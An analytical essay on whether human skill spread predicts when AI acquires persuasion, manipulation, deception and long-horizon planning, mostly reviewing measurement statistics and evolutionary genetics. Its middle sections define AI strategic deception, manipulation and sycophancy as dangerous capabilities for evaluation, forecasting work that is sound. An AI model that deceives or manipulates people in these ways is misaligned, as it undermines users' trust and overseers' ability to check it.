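# Does human skill variation predict when AI gains persuasion, deception and planning abilities?

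## The claim that AI first masters the skills on which people differ most

Artificial intelligence (AI) does not acquire skills in the order in which people find them hard. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, uses these examples to introduce a rule for predicting the order. The rule is that the more the best people outperform the ordinary person at a task after equal training, the earlier AI should take it over. This rule, here called the spread heuristic, relies on skill spread, which is how much people differ in performance on a task, leaving out chance and measurement error. If the heuristic works, it might help predict when AI will gain three abilities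 that matter for AI safety: persuasion and manipulation, deception, and long-horizon planning.

Forecasters usually predict AI progress by extrapolating from how well systems do a task now and how fast they have improved. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) lists cases where this went wrong. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne tied automation to a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, but over the next decade neural networks learned many tasks from examples instead. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that omitted answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, the capabilities that stood out by 2025. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method where AI already does a task at least minimally well. Where AI cannot do the task, or can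 barely do it, there is no trend to extrapolate.

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities face the same gap. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list nine such abilities, including deception, persuasion and manipulation, and long-horizon planning. They urge developers to study weaker models before a large training run and use them to forecast the stronger model's abilities. But when a weak model scores near zero on a test, developers learn little about how soon a stronger one will gain the ability. A ranking of abilities based on human data could at least help testers decide which tests to build first.

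### Moravec's paradox

The heuristic builds on an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), who wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning. He attributed much of the difficulty to hardware, which he estimated was still a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. The best-known version of the observation comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which says that it is comparatively easy to bring a computer to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox, although the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it.

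Moravec (1991) gave an evolutionary explanation in *The Universal Robot*. He argued that human ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, and that large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Rational thought of the kind chess requires is, in his account, perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organized for the job. He came close to the spread heuristic when he added that people fail to appreciate the skill in seeing and moving because everyone has it, but he did not use differences between people to make forecasts. Erdil himself notes this in a conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett that Epoch AI published, though he thinks the idea follows from Moravec's framework.

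### From the brain's algorithms to the gap between people

Erdil considers a skill's age an inadequate explanation. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. To fix the explanation, he first works out what evolution could have improved, relying mainly on two estimates.

Erdil compares the computing power of the brain with that of AI. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts a firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. By that count, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of thirty, so learning up to that age takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. At the end of 2024, Erdil judged that the leading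 AI systems matched or exceeded the brain in computing power, and they learned from much more data than a person ever sees. He holds that performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so if AI has at least as much of the first two and still does worse at some task, the brain must have the better algorithm for it. The estimate is rough, since the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, and treating a firing as one operation is a guess. The conclusion would still hold if the estimate were well off, but if the brain did thousands of times more computing than Erdil supposes, its advantage might come from computing power instead.

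The other estimate compares the brain with the genome. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has some 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would give about 750. On either figure, the brain holds more than a hundred thousand times as much information, so genes cannot specify the strength of each connection. They can encode the brain's general architecture, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, and experience must supply the rest. On this view, evolution searched over designs for a brain that learns.

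So evolutionary optimization means how far natural selection has improved the brain's way of doing a task, not how much people know at birth. For the same reason, the heuristic has to compare people with equal training time. One person may beat another at chess because she has played ten thousand more games, which is a difference in data. Only a gap that remains after equal practice could reflect the algorithm.

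Erdil argues that natural selection will have heavily tuned the algorithm behind a skill if the skill is old and if doing it better led to more surviving offspring. Vision and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too new. Communication is old enough, but for most of its history, communicating better brought little reproductive benefit because other animals were bad at it.

Where natural selection has acted strongly on an ability for a long time, Erdil expects people to end up near the same level. He notes that nobody's genes give them a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, whereas genetic differences could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the ordinary one, so they think skills that everybody has are easy. They rank chess as harder than language and language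 as harder than muscle control, but Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. A large gap between the best performers and the median one (the best-to-median gap) would then be a sign that evolution has done little to refine the underlying algorithm, which should make it easy to beat.

Erdil's best example is chess, where players have Elo ratings calculated from their wins and losses. A middling club player is rated about 1200 and a world champion about 2800. In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil estimates that chess programs needed something like 100,000 times more computing power and software progress to get from 1200 to 2800. Yet human brains differ very little in size or energy use. To Erdil, such a large gap between people with similar brains suggests that evolution never optimized brains for chess, so accidents of genes, upbringing and culture make an enormous difference.

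Measuring a skill gap by the computing AI needs to cross it works only in hindsight. Nobody can say how much computing separates the median negotiator from the best one until AI has passed both. The chess example also shows that "master" is ambiguous, since it could mean passing the median person or passing the best, and a wide gap can put those far apart in time. According to Moravec's early essay, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against experienced amateurs in March 1977. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, twenty years later. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) thought that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and that hardly anyone else could. If that is right, the ordinary player's algorithm is rough and the champion's is much less so. The evolutionary argument then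 predicts that AI will pass the median person early, but it is a much weaker guide to when AI will pass the best.

### Three links that can fail separately

The argument runs from human differences to evolution, from evolution to engineering difficulty, and from difficulty to dates. Each step is a claim of its own:

1. Selection lowers variation. The heuristic also needs this to hold in reverse, so that a small spread is usually a sign of past selection. Other things could produce one. A task with a low ceiling leaves no room to excel, and a task that everyone practises all day may show little spread whatever its history.
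2. Optimized brain algorithms are hard to match. Erdil points out that this assumes better designs were there to be found. If selection hit on the best design early, a further hundred million years would have added nothing. He takes AI's poor showing at some tasks as evidence that the extra time did help, and admits that it is not decisive. It is also partly circular, since AI's poor showing at those tasks is what the heuristic sets out to predict.
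3. Skills that are hard to match come late to AI. This fails wherever developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more data or computing power, or where they put far more money and effort into one skill than into another.

Even if all three links hold as tendencies, the spread of human skill could still be a weak predictor of when AI masters a skill. Suppose, for illustration, that each link is a straight-line relation with a correlation of 0.7 and that nothing else connects skill spread to AI's arrival dates. The correlation between spread and dates is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so spread accounts for roughly 12 percent of the variation in dates. That would help a forecaster who had no other evidence, but it would not settle a dispute about any single skill.

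### Erdil's hedges and his four forecasts

Erdil claims only a tendency. He calls his picture speculative and says it rests on less evidence than he would like. He describes the gap between the median and the best performers as "one signal among many" that "doesn't always work well", and in the conversation with Barnett he acknowledges counterexamples. He treats data as a separate factor and expects AI to master tasks earlier when it can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. With those reservations, he named four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate, in part or in full, before most others.

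- The abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. The skill is new, selection hardly touched it, and researchers speak of large gaps between the typical and the best among them. He saw a shortage of good training data as the one obstacle.
- Software engineering, which is also new and for which sites like GitHub hold abundant data. He judged the gap between typical and top engineers to be substantial, though smaller than the gap in management.
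- Art that needs no bodily skill and no human author, such as novels, music and digital images.
- Large parts of senior management, where he thought people vary enormously. Here he expected AI to make managers more productive without taking their posts, because data are scarce and there are social and legal reasons to keep a person in charge.

He put car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, whose work demands dexterity, at the other end. He thought teachers and pharmacists did not belong in this group, even though they mostly work in person.

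The list's success or failure would be limited evidence about skill spread. Erdil measured none of the gaps, and he calls the evidence for research anecdotal. Each forecast also relies on several considerations, so if AI does well at software, the explanation could be the wide gap between engineers, the newness of the skill or the code on GitHub.

### What a test has to measure

A measured spread in human skill would be valuable because people can be tested today, whereas evolutionary history can't be rerun and is easy to argue both ways. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil's side said that AI quickly picks up skills that evolved recently. Patel replied that holding a long-term plan and carrying it out is what separates people from other animals, which would make planning a recent skill and an early one for AI. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term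 goals. Patel suggested that evolution had instilled those goals, as with a lion stalking a gazelle, and Erdil replied that the genome has too little room to encode much of that kind. Elsewhere he counts agency and long-term planning among the skills on which AI has improved slowly. Social skill is just as hard to place. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape under a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and "social interaction" on the high peaks beside locomotion. Erdil's remarks on communication would put at least part of social interaction much lower.

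The test needs a measure of how much skill varies among people with equal training, and equal training is hard to define. When Erdil's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader cited Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players as proof that people also differ hugely in movement. Another replied that those are not the old skills, and compared running with chess. The best marathon runners take about two hours, and a random thirty-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. But the same person would still lose to a top chess player if given 4.5 times as long to think. The reply is a good one, but it compares the two tasks by time, which happens to suit both. Most pairs of skills have no common unit, and the ranking may depend on the unit chosen.

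The test also needs the date when AI masters each skill. That requires a stated mastery threshold, the human level that AI must pass, which could be the median person, a typical expert or the best person alive. In chess, this choice can move the date by decades. The test must then compare skill spread with three rival explanations: data abundance (how much recorded human performance exists for training), verifiability (how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can score an attempt), and the computing power that developers used on each task. Because the whole argument relies on evolution, it also needs some evidence of evolutionary optimization that does not come from the spread itself.

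These abilities need definitions narrow enough to measure in both people and machines. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgment. Shevlane and colleagues treat the two as one dangerous capability, which includes convincing people of untrue things and getting them to act unethically. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a speaker who changes minds with a sound argument has shown no skill at manipulation.

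Strategic deception means causing a false belief in another party to reach a goal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a survey by Park and colleagues, whose wider definition also includes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and repeating common misinformation. Those behaviours matter for safety, but they have no obvious counterpart in the skill of a human liar. Shevlane and colleagues break that skill into parts that a psychologist could test: making up believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect the listener, and keeping track of what to withhold.

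Long-horizon planning means choosing and revising a long series of dependent actions toward a distant goal. Shevlane and colleagues add that the planner should adapt to obstacles and adversaries, and cope with unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes between making long plans, comparing them, and sticking to the chosen goal, and says that these abilities allow a system to keep up a deception over time. A test of sustained lying will therefore partly measure planning, in both people and AI.

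## Measuring how much people differ in a skill

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, reports in *The range of human intelligence* that the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast. Running's rank in a list of skills would therefore depend on which figure a forecaster picked. A test of the spread heuristic needs a suitable unit and a way to remove differences caused by luck, the choice of people tested and unequal practice.

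### Four measures and the scales they need

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. It works on any scale with equal steps, but it is expressed in the same unit as the scores, so an SD of five seconds in a race can't be compared with an SD of five points in a quiz.

The coefficient of variation removes the unit by dividing the SD by the average. This makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. For example, body temperatures of 36.0 and 37.4 degrees Celsius have a ratio of 1.04, but the same temperatures have a ratio of 1.03 in Fahrenheit and less than 1.01 in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The coefficient therefore suits measures such as seconds, errors and sales, but not IQ points, which have no true zero.

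The best-to-median gap is closest to what Erdil has in mind. As a ratio, it also needs a scale with a true zero. Another weakness is that it grows with the number of people tested. If a skill is normally distributed (a bell curve), the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 SDs above the median, and the best of a million about 4.9. Comparing the median with a fixed percentile, such as the 99th, avoids this problem.

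Elo ratings are calculated from game results alone. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the stronger player's expected share of the game points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 200-point gap gives 76 percent and a 400-point gap gives 91 percent. The 1,600 points between a middling club player and a world champion imply odds of 10,000 to 1. These predictions depend only on rating differences and would stay the same if every rating rose by 1,000, so a player rated 2800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1400.

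Elo gaps are also hard to compare across games, because they depend on how much luck affects a single contest. If one player wins 60 percent of games against another, their ratings are 70 points apart. If they instead play matches of 101 games and only the match results are rated, the better player wins about 98 percent of the matches. That implies a gap of more than 600 points, even though neither player's skill has changed.

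Standardized test scores can't be used to compare how much people differ in different skills, because test designers choose the standard deviation (SD). *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review of research on an inherited metabolic disorder, gives the SD as 15 on the Wechsler intelligence scale and 16 on the Stanford-Binet. If a publisher scaled a face-recognition test and an algebra test to an average of 100 and an SD of 15, the scores would have the same spread on both tests, however much people differed in each skill.

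### One set of performances, several spreads

Even a scale with a true zero leaves many ways to measure how much people differ in a skill. In this invented example, five people each check the same 100 invoices for mistakes, and the faster checkers are also more accurate.

| Score | The five results | Coefficient of variation | Best person against the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 12% | 1.2 times as fast |
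| Wrong judgments | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 | 69% | a quarter of the errors |
| Right judgments | 99, 98, 96, 92, 90 | 4% | 1.03 times as many |
| Rank | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 47% | two places higher |

The counts of wrong and right judgments contain the same information. Both have an SD of about 3.5 invoices, but the average is 5 for wrong judgments and 95 for right ones, so the coefficient of variation is 19 times as large for wrong judgments. Ranks don't measure how far apart people are, because any five people without ties get the ranks one to five, however much they differ.

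Using odds solves part of this problem. The best checker is right 99 times for each error and the middle one 24 times, so the best has about four times the odds of being right. Using the odds of an error instead just inverts the ratio. Elo ratings are also based on odds. But odds still depend on how hard the invoices are, and nobody has a way to make a set of invoices exactly as hard as a set of chess positions.

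Measured differences between people also depend on the length of the task. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of research by a career-advice organization, describes work in which every step has to go right. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one person gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent, they complete a 20-step task 82 and 36 percent of the time. At 100 steps, they complete it 37 and 0.6 percent of the time, a gap of about sixtyfold. Any comparison between a skill used in short tasks and one used in long tasks, such as long-horizon planning, will therefore partly measure the difference in the number of steps.

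### Subtracting chance

Some of the spread in any set of scores is luck. The standard correction uses the variance, which is the square of the SD. If luck is unrelated to skill, then:

observed variance = true variance + error variance

On a test of 20 yes-or-no items, scores will vary from person to person even if everyone has the same true accuracy of 60 percent. The share of correct answers will have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012, so chance alone gives an SD of about 11 percentage points. Among 100 such people, one or two would typically score 85 percent or better, and about two would score 35 percent or worse. In short tests of lie detection, a researcher could easily mistake the top scorers for a gifted minority.

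If people's scores on the same test have an SD of 13 points, the observed variance is 169, of which chance contributes about 120. That leaves 49, so the true SD is about 7 points, roughly half the SD of the raw scores. Lengthening the test to 200 items would reduce the SD from chance to 3.5 points.

Work output has no such formula, so researchers usually measure the same people twice. If output in one week correlates 0.6 with output in the next, then about 60 percent of the variance is stable, and the true SD is 77 percent of the observed SD (the square root of 0.6). This removes luck that changes from week to week, but not lasting luck, such as a salesperson's wealthy territory.

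Chance distorts the best-to-median gap most, because selecting the top score also selects for good luck. In the example where everyone is equally skilled, the top scorer would on average fall back to 60 percent on a new test.

### The people who were never tested

Measured spread also depends on who takes the test. Employers hire people they expect to do well and dismiss some who don't, so a study of current staff misses much of the lower end, an effect called range restriction. In a normal distribution, the SD of the top half is 60 percent of the SD of the whole population, and the SD of the top tenth is 41 percent.

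Real selection is less precise, so it usually removes less of the variation in performance. If an employer takes the top half of applicants on a test that correlates 0.5 with performance, the SD of performance among those hired falls by only about 8 percent. Correcting for range restriction therefore requires knowing how strong the selection was, and a wrong guess can inflate the estimate. Personnel psychologists have had this problem with correlations between hiring tests and job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) is part of a dispute over whether past corrections to those correlations were too large.

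People also choose which jobs to apply for before any employer selects among them. *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms for Cognitive Ability Tests* compares applicants for 80 jobs with a large mixed group of applicants on the Wonderlic, a short test of mental ability. Above the lowest level of job complexity, the SD among applicants for a single job was on average 10 percent smaller than in the mixed group. This effect is modest, but it reflects only who applies, and the test measures general ability instead of skill at the job. Nobody can observe how well people who never considered becoming surgeons would have done the job.

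Range restriction is a problem for the spread heuristic because it affects some skills more than others. Almost everyone walks, so a sample of walkers is nearly the whole population, while a sample of mathematicians has been through two decades of selection. Comparing raw spreads will therefore understate how much people differ in mathematics relative to walking, unless the mathematicians' extra practice widens their spread enough to offset the selection.

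### Equal practice

The heuristic concerns only the differences in skill that remain after equal practice. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), Barnett expects these to be much smaller than the differences measured without adjusting for practice, though he says Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, may still be much better than experts who have practised as much.

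His first explanation is that people confuse competence, meaning what someone can do now, with the ability to learn, which he thinks varies much less. He claims that people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at about the same rate or, more boldly, that most people could learn whatever the best people can if they really tried. He quotes the educator Sal Khan on literacy. About 15 percent of western Europeans could read four centuries ago, and an educated person of the time might have guessed that 20 or 30 percent were capable of learning to read. A survey of reading skill then would have found an enormous spread, mostly due to a lack of schools.

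Literacy is good evidence that a large raw spread in skill can come from training, but weaker evidence about the best-to-median gap after equal training, because learning to read at all is a low threshold. If Barnett is right about learning rates, equal practice would shrink the spread in most skills, leaving the heuristic with much less variation to base predictions on.

Barnett's other explanation covers the differences that practice does not remove. If you broke one randomly chosen part in each of 100 identical machines, some would stop, some would slow down and some would carry on as before, so their output would vary widely even though they share a design. Barnett thinks that people who cannot learn calculus despite trying hard have a "broken part", which could be as ordinary as a wandering mind. He takes the idea from AI Impacts, which concludes that variation among people may reveal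 very little about how hard it is to improve on the human design. This is a serious problem for the spread heuristic, because a wide gap could come from a crude algorithm, as Erdil supposes, or from a very good one that breaks easily.

Holding practice equal is difficult. An experimenter can train beginners for a fixed number of hours, but how much they then differ depends on the number of hours chosen. Suppose two people are equally fast after one hour of practice, and the time each needs for a task then falls in proportion to hours^(−0.3) for one and hours^(−0.4) for the other. The slower learner takes 1.26 times as long after 10 hours and 2.5 times as long after 10,000 hours. In a task where performance soon reaches a limit, the gap would close instead.

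Comparing experts with similar records of practice avoids the problem of a short training period, but it brings back range restriction, since people who made little progress have mostly given up. Adjusting statistically for practice also removes some of the difference in talent, because people who improve quickly often enjoy the activity and practise more. Many old skills have no practice records, since nobody logs the hours a child spends persuading or lying.

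### Wechsler's ratios

The psychologist David Wechsler made the broadest attempt to put human differences on one scale in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. He collected some ninety sets of measurements, on groups of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he divided the score of the 999th person in every thousand, ranked from lowest to highest, by that of the 2nd. He left out the most extreme person at each end to limit the effect of freak results, and he avoided the standard deviation because little of his data followed a normal distribution.

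William Stephenson's review of *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the ratios: 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for card sorting and 3.81 for a hard learning test. In most of the mental and physical abilities listed, people near the top therefore perform about two to three times as well as people near the bottom. If the ratio of best to median equals the ratio of median to worst, an overall ratio of 2.5 means the best is only about 1.6 times the median.

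Several of these ratios mean little, although together they seem to count against the heuristic, which cannot rank skills that barely differ in spread. Wechsler's ratio, for example, depends on the average that the test's designers chose. With an average of 100 and an SD of 15, his cut-offs fall at IQs of about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If the designers had set the average at 200, the same people would have scored 157 and 243, a ratio of 1.5.

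Stephenson made a similar objection using real scores. On a timed intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He expected the ratio to rise with more questions and more time, and to reach the hundreds if a wide enough range of people took the test. He accepted Wechsler's figures for physical traits but thought psychological differences would be much larger. He was probably right that changing the test can make the ratio larger, but his example gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 8 to one of 2.5.

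Wechsler did not control for practice either. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a commentary from psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, points out that he used "capacity" to mean a person's present ability, not the most that person could achieve. His ratios are a reason not to assume that the best people are always hundreds of times better than the rest, but they depend too much on the units of measurement to rank one skill against another.

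### Output at work

Job output usually has a true zero, so the coefficient of variation makes sense. Personnel psychologists call it SDp, the SD of output as a percentage of average output. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) combined earlier studies and was the first to adjust them for both measurement error and range restriction. It sorted jobs by complexity, meaning how much information a worker has to process. SDp was about 19 percent in low-complexity jobs, 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 percent in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs were treated separately and had considerably larger values.

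By these numbers, a worker one SD above the average produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one SD below it in a simple job, 1.9 times as much in one of medium complexity and 2.8 times as much in a complex one. These gaps are much smaller than the tenfold differences people often quote for programmers or scientists.

The high-complexity figure also shows the limits of a single summary number. If output were normally distributed with an SDp of 48 percent, nearly 2 workers in 100 would have negative output. As Daniel and Todd note in *How much does performance differ between people?*, Hunter and colleagues found that output in these jobs was not normally distributed, but their article does not give enough detail to work out how much the very best workers produce.

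The largest differences appear in work that relies on recently evolved mental skills, which fits the heuristic, but job complexity could produce the same pattern even if evolution played no part. A complex job has more steps at which a small advantage can multiply, and it gives workers more freedom in how they do it. Jobs also differ in training, since a lawyer and a mail carrier have not had equal time to learn.

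It is also hard to decide what counts as output. *How good are the best?* (2012) quotes a summary of this research in which the output of the top tenth in professional and sales jobs is 80 percent above the average. The summary's author warns that the measures include the number of patients a doctor sees, which may have little to do with the value of the work. By that measure, a doctor who hurries would look more skilled. Sales revenue reflects the product, the territory and the hours worked as well as any skill at persuasion.

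### The dispute over star performers

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that psychologists were wrong to assume that human performance is normally distributed. They counted achievements instead of using supervisors' ratings, because companies often train managers to grade on a bell curve. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law, in which extreme results are far more common than under a bell curve. Some power laws have infinite variance, so the SD keeps growing as the sample gets larger and is no use as a measure of how much people differ.

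Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers who had published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. A power law fitted better than a normal distribution in every field. Among 25,006 agricultural scientists, 460 had ten or more papers, while a normal distribution predicts about 35. In their other studies, 64 of 3,313 Grammy nominees had more than ten nominations, compared with a prediction of 5, and 173 members of the US House of Representatives had served more than 13 terms, compared with a prediction of no more than 13 members.

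The counts leave little doubt that achievements are very unequal, but skill may not be as unequal. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme shapes of the distributions may come from the measures. They set out seven conditions that a measure must meet to support conclusions about the distribution of job performance, including that it must reflect people's behaviour and combine many behaviours.

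If 10,000 equally gifted actors each received award nominations at random, averaging 0.5 per career, about 3,900 would get at least one. Of these, 77 percent would have exactly one, about 140 would have three or more, and about 18 would have four or more. A list of nominees would seem to show many ordinary actors and a few stars, even though all are equally talented. Combining scores from thousands of small pieces of each actor's work would remove most of this illusion.

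Chance of that kind cannot explain why 460 agricultural scientists have ten or more papers, but factors other than skill could. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit, so the head of a large laboratory is credited with a paper whenever a team member publishes. They also included only researchers with at least one paper in a top journal, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed. And a long career in Congress may be due more to a safe seat than to political ability.

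The power law itself is also doubtful. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared it only with the normal distribution, so a third distribution could fit better than either. 80,000 Hours judges that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, usually fits such data better than a power law. A log-normal distribution arises naturally when output is the product of several abilities, such as intelligence, effort and social skill, even if people differ only modestly in each.

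Markets can further exaggerate small differences in skill. Daniel and Todd report that the top 1 percent of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author. One reader replied that such an author is probably only slightly more talented, with a slightly better marketing team, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Across the fields that Daniel and Todd examined, the top 1 percent account for between 4 percent and over 80 percent of the total. Ranking skills by those shares would largely reflect how unequally each market distributes success.

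A better way to look for skill in such data is to test whether early success predicts later success, which it should not do if the gaps between people are due to luck. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, do predict later achievements in mathematics, so at least part of the inequality among mathematicians reflects lasting differences between them. The correlation does not show how large those differences are, or how much of them would remain if everyone had the same training.

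### Choosing a measure

None of these datasets was built to compare skills, so a test of the heuristic needs a procedure that it can apply to all of them:

1. Fix the task, its length and the amount of practice before looking at any scores. Use people from the general population where possible, and keep those who drop out in the count.
2. Choose a unit with a true zero, such as the time needed to reach a fixed standard. Where no such unit exists, use the odds of success or of beating the median person.
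3. Test everyone at least twice and subtract the error variance. Correct for range restriction only if the strength of the selection is known.
4. Compare the 99th percentile with the median, and report the coefficient of variation alongside it if the unit allows.
5. Repeat the comparison in another reasonable unit. If the order of the skills changes, the data cannot rank them.

Published spreads rarely come with all of this, but some warning signs are easy to spot. One is that many people score at the very bottom or top of the scale. AI Impacts cites a round of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. This made the ratio of best to worst infinite, and easier questions would have made it finite. A spread is also suspect if it shrinks sharply when the test gets longer, if the sample contains only winners,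 or if the score counts rewards that other people give, such as votes and citations. If two very different skills have exactly the same SD, someone has probably standardized the scores.

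## Checking whether skill differences reveal evolutionary optimization

A good measure of skill spread helps the heuristic only if natural selection tends to make people alike. Erdil assumes this when he treats a small gap between people as a sign of heavy optimization. A theorem in biology supports the idea, but measurements of animals and plants fit it poorly.

### Why selection should use up variation

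The statistician Ronald Fisher published the theorem in 1930. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* that, under the theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness in each generation by a proportion equal to the additive genetic variance in relative fitness. Fitness is an individual's contribution to the genes of the next generation, which they measure by counting offspring. Relative fitness is that count divided by the population's average. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variance that parents reliably pass on.

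Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant that gives its carriers 2.2 offspring on average, the other half has 1.8, and all offspring inherit their parent's variant. The population average is 2, so relative fitness is either 1.1 or 0.9, and its variance is 0.01. In the next generation, 55 percent carry the better variant and the average rises to 2.02, the 1 percent gain that the theorem predicts. After 23 generations, 99 percent carry it and the variance has fallen to about 0.0003, so the next gain will be only 0.03 percent.

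Selection on a skill should work the same way if the skill affects how many children people have. A long history of selection would then leave a high average level of the skill and little heritable variation in it.

Selection favours fitness by definition, so if this process ran to completion in nature, fitness would have no heritable variation left. Bonnet and colleagues estimated how much remains, using lifetime offspring counts for 249,430 birds and mammals in 19 wild populations. They found clear evidence of heritable variation in fitness in only about half of the populations, but the average additive genetic variance in relative fitness was 0.185. Inherited differences alone therefore produce a standard deviation of about 43 percent of average fitness, which is a wide spread.

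At that rate, selection alone would raise average fitness by 18.5 percent per generation, but none of the populations showed the exponential growth this implies. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that other processes, such as mutation, genes arriving from other populations or a changing environment, cancelled the gains. Some of these processes also add new variation as selection removes existing variation.

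### Two ways to compare genetic variation

For years, biologists thought that traits closely tied to reproduction had little genetic variation left. They were comparing traits by heritability, the share of a population's total variance in a trait that comes from inherited differences. Two 1987 papers by Mousseau and Roff, cited in *Heritability is not Evolvability* (Hansen, Pélabon and Houle, 2011), found lower heritability for life-history traits, such as fertility and survival, than for body measurements. Fisher's theorem would suggest this pattern, because life-history traits affect the number of offspring most directly.

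In 1992 David Houle compared the same kinds of trait in another way. He divided the genetic variation by the trait's average, and found more of it in life-history traits than in body measurements. Both results can be true because the two measures have different denominators:

heritability = additive genetic variance / total variance

mean-scaled variance = additive genetic variance / average²

Hansen and colleagues confirmed Houle's result with 1,465 estimates from 157 studies. The table below uses their medians to show roughly what each kind of trait would look like if its average were 100.

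| Trait | Heritability | Genetic variance | Total variance | Total SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body size, as a length | 0.35 | 9 | 26 | 5 |
| Body size, as weight or volume | 0.27 | 94 | 348 | 19 |
| Life history | 0.16 | 95 | 594 | 24 |
| Behaviour | 0.26 | 193 | 742 | 27 |

The life-history trait has about ten times the genetic variance of the length but less than half its heritability, because its total variance is 23 times as large. Across the whole dataset, genetic variance and heritability each predict only about 1 percent of the variation in the other.

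The spread heuristic predicts that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction vary least. The last column, the most important one for this heuristic, shows that they vary more than body size does. Part of the difference arises because body size is measured as length. An animal that grows 1 percent in every direction gains about 3 percent in weight, so using weight instead closes most of the gap but doesn't reverse it.

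Hansen and colleagues suggest that mutations and accidents can damage a trait in more places if it has many interacting parts. Fertility depends on most of the body working properly, so almost any fault can reduce it. If the same is true of skills, a wide spread in ability may show only that a skill has many parts. Running a company has more parts than recognizing a smell, so ability at it could vary more even if evolution had optimized both equally.

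The low heritability of life-history traits therefore doesn't justify the heuristic. Heritability can even stay constant while selection makes individuals more alike, because selection for a middle value reduces the genetic and environmental parts of the variance by the same proportion within a generation.

### Mutation and the spread of intelligence

New mutations keep replacing the variation that selection removes. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, each person inherits around 70 new mutations, which are far more likely to be harmful or neutral than helpful. Selection removes slightly harmful variants slowly. Mutation-selection balance is the point at which selection removes harmful variants as fast as mutation adds them.

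In a simple model where one faulty copy of a gene is enough to do harm, the share of faulty copies at this balance is the mutation rate divided by the fraction of offspring that a carrier loses. Suppose 5,000 genes affect a skill and mutation breaks 1 in 100,000 copies of each gene per generation. Each faulty copy lowers a person's score by one point and their number of offspring by 1 percent. Then 0.00001 / 0.01, or 0.1 percent, of copies are faulty. People have two copies of each gene, so the average person carries 10 faulty ones, with an SD of about 3. Another million years of the same selection would not reduce that spread.

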